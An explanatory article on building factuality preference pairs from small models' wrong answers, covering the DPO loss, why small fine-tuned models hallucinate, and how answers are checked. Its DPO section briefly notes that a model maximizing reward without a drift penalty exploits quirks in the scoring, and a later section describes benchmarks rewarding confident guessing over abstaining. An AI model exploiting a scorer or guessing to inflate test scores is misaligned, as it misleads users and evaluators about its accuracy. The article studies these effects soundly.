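# Using model-generated errors as dispreferred examples in factuality training

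## Dispreferred examples and how factuality training uses them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. One way to reduce false statements is to train a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one true and one false, so that it learns to favour the true one. This training often requires tens of thousands of false answers, which small models can supply because they make many mistakes and cost little to run. The practical question is whether a small model's mistakes can teach a better model to be accurate.

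Developers already train on data of roughly this kind. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly released model family, describes a training stage that draws partly on pairs in which a larger model wrote the preferred answer and a smaller model wrote the other. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, report that there were 125,000 such pairs. Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), wrote all the preferred answers, and Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many, wrote all the dispreferred ones. Answers were therefore labelled by the size of the model that wrote them. This method is meant to improve general quality, and whether it also improves truthfulness is a separate question.

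A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected, or dispreferred. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen answer is Canberra and the rejected answer could be Sydney, a common error. The model that writes an answer for the training data is the generator, and the model being trained is the target model. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), who use this example in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, warn that human annotators may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the bare word "Canberra". Training on a pair marked that way would teach the target model the error.

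The example is a little too favorable to the method. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get country capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text. Facts like the birthday of a little-known person are harder.

A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital has produced a hallucination, which is a fluent statement that is false or that its source text does not support. Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world, and faithfulness is whether the text in the prompt supports it. If a prompt contains a brochure that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital, and the user asks which city the brochure gives, the answer "Sydney" is faithful but not factual. Two surveys, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Reliable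 and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), use this distinction to classify hallucinations.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" more narrowly, for output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. By this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it says the most recent Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. The distinction is useful for tracing the cause of an error, but it matters less for building preference pairs, where the label should ideally depend only on whether the answer is true.

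### Why imitation gives no direct signal against a falsehood

The usual first step after a model's initial training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The SFT loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the next token in the given answer, such as "Canberra" where the answer names a city.

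Suppose that two models both assign probability 0.6 to "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". One assigns the remaining 0.4 to "Sydney", while the other spreads it over harmless openings such as "the city of", which lead to correct sentences. The SFT loss on "Canberra" is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, for both, although the first model names the wrong city four times in ten. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of "Canberra" lowers the total probability of the alternatives, but SFT has no way to single out the false one. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, add that the tokens of a rejected answer can even become more likely during SFT, along with those of the chosen one. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shares every word but the last with the true sentence, so training on the true sentence makes the shared words more likely.

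Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, has the same gap. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that the model sees only positive examples of fluent language, with no statement labelled false. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is right nearly every time, but it gets a very high loss whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, gets a lower loss even though it is correct less often.

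An earlier remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a term to the loss that lowers the probability of tokens marked as undesirable. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues developed it in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to reduce repetitive text.

### The DPO loss

Much factuality training now uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which puts the rejected answer into the loss next to the chosen one. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model that scores answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the pairs themselves can pursue the same objective:

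$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)}
$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>w</sub> the chosen answer (the "winner") and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one (the "loser"). 𝒟 is the set of preference pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over those pairs. π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the target model, with its current parameters θ, gives to the whole answer *y*. π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy of the target model from before this stage of training. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = ½. The developer sets the positive constant β.

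The fraction compares the target model with its own starting point, so its logarithm, *s*(*y*), measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. The loss subtracts the value for Sydney from the value for Canberra and multiplies the difference by β to get a margin, which σ converts into a predicted probability that a judge would prefer Canberra. Before the first update, the target and reference models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, however likely "Sydney" was to begin with. If training then doubles the probability of the Canberra answer and halves that of the Sydney answer, with β at 0.1, the margin becomes 0.1 × ln 4, about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two values, it also falls if both answers become less likely and Sydney's probability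 falls by a larger factor. A rejected answer is therefore best described as one that training makes less likely *relative to* the chosen one.

The reference model therefore supplies the baseline. Without it, the loss would depend on how common each answer's wording was before training. β sets how far the target model must move from that baseline to reach a given degree of preference. To reach a predicted probability of 0.9, the margin has to be ln 9, about 2.2. With β at 0.5, training must shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of 81; with β at 0.1, by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The second factor is less extreme than it looks for long answers, whose probability is a product over hundreds of tokens. The smaller β is, the further the target model can move from the reference. In the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss, β is the weight on a penalty for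 drifting from the reference. The penalty is there because a model trained to maximize reward without it tends to exploit quirks in the scoring.

Some recipes use a modified version, such as the one in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), which divides each logarithm by the answer's length in tokens to reduce a bias towards long answers.

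### Where the rejected answers come from

Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote *y*<sub>l</sub>. In practice there are four main sources.

- **A smaller model.** Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, train an 8-billion-parameter target on pairs in which, for example, a 3-billion-parameter model writes the chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family writes the rejected one.
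- **The target model itself.** Tian and colleagues sample several answers to each prompt from the model they are about to train, score them for truthfulness, and reject the lower-scoring answer in each pair.
- **Injected errors.** A rule or a prompted model puts a mistake into a correct text on purpose, as when Chaduvula and colleagues have a language model add plausible false claims to factual answers.
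- **A stronger model asked to err.** A developer prompts a model more capable than the target to write a convincing wrong answer from scratch.

These sources differ in how close the errors are to the target's own. On-policy answers are sampled from the current target model, and off-policy answers come from anywhere else. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organise their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, around this distinction because it determines which mistakes training can address. Off-policy data can show the target text that it would seldom write itself, but can miss errors that arise only after the target's own opening words. A small model's "Sydney" is off-policy from the start. The target's own samples are on-policy when training begins, but become off-policy as the target changes unless they are replaced with new ones, which is why Zhao and colleagues class ordinary DPO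 on a fixed dataset as off-policy.

### What a rejected answer can teach

Whether training on such pairs works or fails, the rejected answers may have had any of three different effects, and a drop in the loss is not enough to tell which.

The narrowest use of a dispreferred example is to lower the chance of one false statement. After training, the target model names Sydney less often when asked for the capital of Australia. The benefit is proportional to how often the model would have made that mistake, and its answers to other questions may not change.

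More broadly, the target may learn a general habit, such as not inventing details. If thousands of rejected answers contain made-up dates and the chosen ones do not, a disposition against made-up dates accounts for the difference more simply than thousands of separate corrections. Delta learning, which trains a model to prefer one model's answers over a weaker model's, depends on this sort of generalisation. Geng and colleagues hypothesise that preference training can raise the target's quality above that of the chosen answers, even when those answers are no better than what the target can already write and imitating them would not help. Their intuition is that the difference between the chosen and rejected answers indicates a direction of improvement, which a strong model can follow beyond both. Quality here includes mathematics, coding and instruction-following as well as truth, so a direction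 that improves the average need not be the one that removes falsehoods. The model can also take a good habit too far, for example by avoiding errors about capitals by never naming a city, which makes it useless to anyone asking about them.

The least welcome possibility is that the target learns the style of whoever wrote the answers. Curci and colleagues give a simple formula for the case in which one fixed model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, independently of each other. Take any surface feature *f*, such as the use of bullet points, and let *p*<sub>c</sub> and *p*<sub>r</sub> be the shares of chosen and rejected answers that have it. Somebody who looks at this feature alone, and tosses a coin when it does not separate the two answers, identifies the chosen one with accuracy

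$$
\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert .
$$

Suppose 80% of the chosen answers have bullet points and 30% of the rejected ones do. Consider guessing that the answer with bullet points is the chosen one, and flipping a coin when both answers have them or neither does. In 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7), only the chosen answer has bullet points, so the guess is right. Another 38% of pairs are decided by the coin, which is right half the time. The guesses are therefore right 75% of the time without any check of whether the answers are true. Collecting more pairs does not help, because the gap is a fixed difference between the two models that wrote the answers. Checking only the overall average can also miss the problem. The larger model might use more bullet points in one subject and fewer in another, so that the differences cancel in the total but still reliably identify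 the chosen answer within each subject.

Under DPO, the target can use such a cue to lower its loss by writing more like the large generator and less like the small one, and it may still answer "Sydney", only with better formatting. Blank and colleagues extend the reasoning to traits that no single answer displays. When one fixed writer produces all the preferred answers and another produces all the dispreferred ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two writers give to an answer. Any systematic difference between the writers affects that ratio, including a tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. The problem should be milder when the target writes both answers, because the writer's identity then no longer reveals the label, though style can still correlate with the label if, for example, the true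 answers tend to be shorter.

None of these effects supplies a fact that the target lacks. A habit or a style contains no information about Australia, and a rejected answer rules out only one possibility, which helps much more when there are two serious candidates than when there are hundreds. If the target has no information about somebody's birthday, rejecting "September 10" leaves 364 other dates and improves a guess from one chance in 365 to one in 364. The probability removed from the wrong answer may also shift to another wrong answer. A target that already gives Canberra a fairly high probability will probably produce it more often once "Sydney" becomes less likely, but one that does not may answer "Melbourne" instead.

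The mathematics of DPO has the same character. For a reward *r*, Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under the drift penalty is

$$
\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),
$$

which is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. An answer that the reference model hardly ever gives stays rare unless its reward is very large compared with β. Zhao and colleagues accordingly describe preference training on fixed data as mostly a redistribution among things the model can already do. They allow for exceptions when the chosen answers come from a much stronger generator, and the chosen half of a pair can indeed carry a new fact: the word "Canberra" is right there. But then the chosen answer has done the teaching, and SFT could have used it too.

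Rejected answers are more useful when the target model has learned the right answer but still sometimes gives a wrong one, or when it could learn to answer "I don't know". Tian and colleagues base their method on evidence that this kind of improvement is possible. In simple question-answering, large models show systematic signs of uncertainty on the statements that turn out to be unreliable.

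## Why small fine-tuned models hallucinate, and how much

Small models readily produce false answers because they store fewer facts than large models, and fine-tuning often teaches them to answer even when they don't know the answer. Most of the experiments behind this account date from 2023 and 2024, and several used larger models, so it matters which model each result comes from.

### Fewer stored facts

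A model that answers from memory can use only what its parameters encode, and a smaller model can encode less. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*. They trained models of 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch, using only facts from a knowledge graph. Each fact in a knowledge graph links a subject to an object through a relation, such as an album to the name of one of its tracks. They then gave each model a subject and a relation and asked it for the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the training data did not contain it for that subject and relation. With ordinary training text it is hard to tell whether a model forgot a fact or never saw it, but here the researchers knew which facts each model had seen.

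On a fixed set of facts, larger and longer-trained models hallucinated less. For a model of fixed size, adding facts raised the hallucination rate because there was more to remember. After its longest training on the smallest dataset (roughly 6.5 million facts), the largest model was still wrong on about 5% of the facts it had seen when its answers were sampled at random, and about 1.5% when its most likely answer was used. Reaching 5% took at least 20 passes through the data and a model about ten times larger than is usually recommended for that much data. On facts absent from training, every model was wrong at least half the time.

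These small models are not chatbots, and they saw each fact in only one form. Ordinary text repeats popular facts in many wordings, which Hron and colleagues suspect makes them easier to retain. The facts a small chatbot doesn't know should therefore be mostly rarer ones.

Some gaps remain at any size. OpenAI, in the technical paper behind its 2025 article, proves a lower bound on errors after pretraining for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern predicts. With probability of at least 99%,

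$$
e \;\ge\; q - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} .
$$

Here *e* is the model's error rate, and *N* is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, *q*, is the share of those examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. The term δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated and is usually small after pretraining. The term *m* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. For birthdays and a hundred million examples, the two fractions add up to about 0.02. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong.

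The bound applies to every training algorithm, and so to models of every size. A model can avoid the bound by always answering "I don't know", but then its probabilities no longer match the training text and δ is large. Size matters more for errors that the same paper attributes to poor models, which cannot represent a pattern in the data. An extreme case is the trigram model of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of", so it cannot use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the "She" and "He" versions of the sentence are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time. A small model therefore makes errors because of its limited capacity, in addition to those the bound implies for all models.

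A small model's errors may also be easier to spot, which would help whoever labels them. Hron and colleagues trained detectors to recognise hallucinated answers and found that detection got harder as the model that wrote the answers got larger. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, exaggerates the trend because a detector that guesses at random scores an area equal to the share of answers that are wrong, so the baseline is higher for models that err more often.

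In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to write summaries and used each model's internal activity to detect its unfaithful ones. The detection score (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.81 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.68 at 1.5 billion and 0.56 at 3 billion. But F1 also depends on how common unfaithful summaries are, and their share fell from 76% to 52% and then 31%. The published figures imply that the detectors caught 72%, 79% and 68% of the unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged about 17%, 57% and 33% of the sound ones. By these rates, the smallest model's errors were the easiest to detect, but the 3-billion-parameter model's were no harder to detect than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's.

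### Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know

When a model doesn't know the answer to a question, it could decline, and SFT is part of the reason it gives a wrong answer instead. People or a stronger model wrote the answers it is trained to imitate, and some of those answers contain facts it never learned. Reproducing these facts still lowers the loss. The model can retrieve a fact it learned in pretraining, but for an unknown fact it has to memorise the answer or learn what answers to such questions generally look like. If it learns the general pattern, it also applies that pattern to new questions and invents plausible answers.

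Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this explanation into a testable prediction. They proposed that a model learns one "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions, namely the distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar training examples:

$$
P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i).
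$$

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the training signal for example *i*, such as the answer to imitate, and ℒ is the loss. The formula does not include the question, so the guess should depend only on the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in training.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In the training data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while those to unfamiliar questions were all B or C. The fine-tuned model favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but as the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C. In a second experiment, with trivia questions, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know"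 labels at random, the model's replies no longer depended on familiarity.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and to abstain when abstaining scored 0. A small generator's hallucinations therefore come partly from its fine-tuning data, and a developer can change them by changing that data.

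Training on unknown answers can also damage knowledge that the model already has. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) turned facts from the database Wikidata into short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". They collected 170 answers to each from PaLM 2-S, the middle size of Google's five PaLM 2 models. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on separate questions that it had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

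The model learned unknown answers much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had memorised them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped. A linear formula fits the results well (*R*² = 0.86):

$$
\text{Accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}
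$$

|*D*| is the size of the dataset, and the two *N*s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. On a half-and-half dataset, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything about 36.4%.

The damage was greatest when every training fact was unknown to the model. On test questions that the original model had always answered correctly when giving its most likely answer, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question absent from the training data, which suggests that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without a basis.

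As in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" helped. On the half-and-half dataset, at the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

Small models are often fine-tuned to imitate a stronger one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, training them on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 17% correct to 10%, and the 13-billion-parameter version from 20% to 15%. The models did learn ChatGPT's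 style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained one 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

The falling scores are a poor match for the harm that Gekhman and colleagues later measured, because Gudibande and colleagues trained for a single pass, and in the later experiment unknown facts did harm only after many passes. Gudibande and colleagues blame a mismatch between conversational training data and the format of the test. When they trained instead on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs written by ChatGPT, the scores rose to 22% and 27%. Imitating a stronger model does not always make a small model less accurate, but it can make its wrong answers sound more confident.

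*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues from the same year, in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that a place is in Hubbard County might then name Hubbard County where it is irrelevant. The paper also notes that earlier studies mostly mixed several types of knowledge in training, which makes it hard to tell which type causes the harm. In summarisation, by contrast, the source text supplies the facts. When Lakara and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to imitate reference summaries, faithfulness rose slightly at every model size.

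The two causes should reinforce each other. A small model knows fewer of the answers in any given fine-tuning set, so the same data should train it to guess more. This is an inference, because none of the four older studies varied both model size and how many of the answers the model already knew. Hron and colleagues tested very small models but did not fine-tune them as chatbots. Gekhman and colleagues used one mid-sized model, and Kang and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes but did not measure how many of the answers each model already knew.

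### Why scoring rewards a guess

Developers could select against guessing later in development, but common tests favour it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy even when *p* is tiny. OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. This incentive is the same for models of any size, but a small model guesses wrong more often because *p* is low on more questions.

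The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

$$
p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p > t .
$$

At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

The scoring method can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o4-mini model was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% and abstained 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% and abstained 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

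A small model does not need much knowledge to abstain well. In OpenAI's example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in that language, while a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. A high hallucination rate in a small model therefore reflects its training as well as its size.

### Current rates

Published rates depend heavily on the task and on what counts as an error. When answering from memory, without a source, the two OpenAI models answered 26% and 75% of the questions incorrectly, although OpenAI does not state their sizes. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA of 2023, before any imitation training, failed to give the expected answer to 83% of the Natural Questions items.

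Hallucination rates are lower when the model summarises a supplied text. For Qwen2.5 models without further training, Lakara and colleagues found that the source did not support 28% of statements at 0.5 billion parameters, 19% at 1.5 billion, 9% at 3 billion and 5% at 7 billion. The share of summaries with at least one error is higher. If summaries contain ten statements, each with an independent 9% chance of being unsupported, about 61% of the summaries will contain an error. Missing knowledge explains few of these mistakes, since the facts are in the prompt. They are closer to the errors of a poor model, which fails to use information it has.

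Model size predicts the hallucination rate well within the Qwen2.5 family, but not across families. Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade answers to general prompts from 0 to 10 for factuality and counted scores below 5 as hallucinations. Before any further training, Gemma-2-2B hallucinated in 9.8% of its answers. Qwen3-8B, which has about four times as many parameters, hallucinated in 42.4%, close to the 43.2% of Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts did not test only recall, and the grader was a language model, though its scores correlated well with human ones (0.8). Still, a gap this wide is hard to attribute to grading noise. Differences in training data, or in how much detail each model includes, could also contribute.

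Even within a family, the larger model does not always hallucinate less. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), a study of why models answer when they should abstain, compares the "FC rate" of two model sizes in each of five families. This rate is apparently how often a model falsely commits to an answer. The larger model has the lower rate in four families. In Qwen, for example, the rate is 0.127 at 9 billion parameters and 0.380 at 4 billion. In Ministral, the larger model has the higher rate, with 0.380 at 14 billion parameters and 0.252 at 3 billion. Parameter count is therefore only a rough guide, and a developer who wants a generator that makes many mistakes has to measure the rate on the intended prompts.

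### What this means for a generator

Small models therefore make many errors, but many of these arise because the generator lacks a fact that the target model may already have. Two questions from the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues show what difference this makes, with PaLM 2-S as the target.

When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, PaLM 2-S sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes gave Belmopan, the national capital. A small generator that has learned nothing about the district might happen to answer "Belmopan" too. If the target model gives both answers, as PaLM 2-S did, training it to prefer "Punta Gorda" over "Belmopan" could make it answer correctly more often. A target that always answers "Punta Gorda" would gain little from the same pair.

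When asked where Benedict is located, PaLM 2-S answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct Hubbard County. Training the target model to reject a small generator's "Louisiana" would leave the target's other wrong answers in place. The preferred answer, "Hubbard County", would be new to the target model, much like the unknown examples that did harm in supervised fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues note that preference training with DPO may carry the same risk, but they did not test it.

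## Turning a small model's output into a labelled pair

A small model's wrong answer is useful as training data only after a developer has confirmed that it is wrong and found a better answer to pair with it. The work has five steps: choose prompts, sample answers from the small model, check them, pair each false answer with a better one, and filter the pairs. Sampling is easy, but checking is hard, and any mistake in it leads to wrong labels.

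The prompts need checkable answers. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used biographies because a detail such as a birthplace is either right or wrong and is usually on Wikipedia. It also helps if the prompts cover many topics. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on preference pairs and tested it on topics absent from the training data. Training on one question for each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0% correct sentences, while training on three questions for each of 894 topics, the same total, gave 65.0%.

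The number of answers to sample depends on how often the generator makes errors. If a fifth of its answers contain an error, a single sample usually provides no dispreferred example, but five independent samples include at least one about two-thirds of the time.

### Why model size is not a label

Delta learning skips the check and labels the larger model's answer as preferred. This works fairly well for general quality. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers from the 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and it preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of them.

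Pairing answers by model size works less well for facts. PopQA is a test of short factual questions, many of them about obscure people, places and works. Geng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter target model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, gets 29.6% of it right, and Qwen2.5 1.5B gets 15.4%. Suppose a developer always labels the larger model's answer as preferred, and assume for now that the two models' errors are independent. The larger model is right and the smaller one wrong, as the label implies, in 0.296 × 0.846, or about 25% of pairs. Both are wrong in 60%, and training on those pairs makes one false answer more likely relative to another. In 11% only the smaller model is right, and in 5% both are.

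Real errors are correlated, because models are trained on similar text and tend to miss the same obscure facts. Let *c* be the share of questions that both models get right. Then only the larger model is right on 0.296 − *c* of the questions, only the smaller on 0.154 − *c*, and neither on 0.55 + *c*. If the larger model gets right every question that the smaller one does, *c* reaches its maximum of 0.154.

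| Share of pairs | Independent errors | Partial overlap (*c* = 0.10) | Small model knows only what the large one knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger right, smaller wrong | 25.0% | 19.6% | 14.2% |
| Both wrong | 59.6% | 65.0% | 70.4% |
| Larger wrong, smaller right | 10.8% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Both right | 4.6% | 10.0% | 15.4% |

Correlation between the two models' errors removes useful and reversed pairs in equal numbers, so the difference between their shares is always the accuracy gap, 14.2 points. As correlation rises, the larger model's answer is more likely to be the right one when exactly one is right, but such pairs become rarer. A developer who wants 10,000 useful pairs from these two models would need between 40,000 and 70,000 questions and a way to identify the useful pairs.

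The contrast is sharper for the two Qwen models that GPT-4o judged. On PopQA, the 3-billion-parameter version scores 15.7%, only 0.3 points above the smaller one. If the two models' errors were independent, the larger model would be right and the smaller one wrong in 13.3% of pairs, and the reverse would be true in 13.0%. Size predicts which of these models a judge will prefer on general prompts, but on questions like PopQA's it is about as good as chance at predicting which answer is correct.

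### Checking against a known answer

The check is simplest when the question comes with a reference answer. Exact matching is too strict, so developers often have a language model compare the small model's answer with the reference. *Inside-Out* (2025) instructs its judge to ignore spelling errors, synonyms, abbreviations and hedges. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that an AI judge was 92% accurate for short answers and 94% for long ones on a sample of 500 facts.

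When an AI judge labels the answers, the direction of its errors matters as much as their number. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions with official answers, an AI judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. It marked 37.9% of the answers incorrect, so more than a quarter of its rejections were of correct answers. Some of these were just less specific than the official answer. A developer who used the rejected answers as dispreferred examples would train the target model against some correct ones.

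A small generator has an advantage here because so few of its answers are correct. The legal judge rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the incorrect ones. If those rates held on PopQA, only about 3% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rejected answers would be correct. Errors would be more common on the chosen side, where about 8% of the answers accepted from the 8-billion-parameter model would be wrong.

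### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography has no single reference answer to match. Min and colleagues divide it into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information, and look for each one in a knowledge source. The FActScore of an answer *y* is the share of its facts that the source supports:

$$
f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,]
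$$

Here *A*<sub>y</sub> is the list of atomic facts, *C* is the source, and the bracket equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 otherwise. A biography with 21 supported facts out of 30 scores 0.7. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated the checking. A language model extracts the facts, a search system retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and another model labels each fact true or false.

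The paper reports an error rate below 2% for this automated version, measured as the gap between the average automatic and human scores, using the best variant of the checker for each model. Errors in individual verdicts can cancel out in an average, but a preference pair depends on each one. If 40 of 100 facts are false, and a checker passes ten of the false ones and flags ten of the true ones, its score of 60% is correct, but a quarter of the facts it flagged are true.

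In the experiments on ChatGPT's biographies, a checker that used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model came within 0.4 points of the human average, but its F1 for finding unsupported facts was only 70.5 out of 100. A checker that used ChatGPT missed the average by 6.8 points but had an F1 of 80.2, so it would be the better labeller despite its less accurate estimate of the average.

An unsupported claim can also be true. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people, none supported by Wikipedia, and searched the web for them. They confirmed three, including one about a memoir missing from Wikipedia. A small model makes the most mistakes about such people, so a developer can't simply avoid them. The score also ignores omissions, so an answer with fewer, safer claims can score higher than a more informative one.

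### Checking against a source document

Checking dozens of facts per answer with a large model is expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a 770-million-parameter checker that reads a document and a sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1. A sentence that scores above 0.5 counts as supported. If there are several documents, support from one is enough.

GPT-4 generated much of the checker's training data. It wrote pairs of sentences that establish a fact only in combination, then wrote one document containing both sentences and another leaving one out. The two documents look much alike, but only the complete one supports the claim, so the checker has to learn to combine evidence from different sentences.

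On human-labelled tests, MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for the version of GPT-4 available at the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so MiniCheck's error rates on the two kinds of claim averaged about 25%. Checking 13,000 items cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. On answers to questions written by experts, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was only 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

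Some of that error comes from the tests. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, re-examined 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks and found 9.1% ambiguous and 6.7% mislabelled. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, the score of a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck rose from 73.4 to 81.2 on macro F1, which averages the F1 for supported and unsupported claims. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, reached 88.7 with nine worked examples in its prompt. MiniCheck did worst on claims that need several steps of reasoning. On one benchmark of such claims, it scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1.

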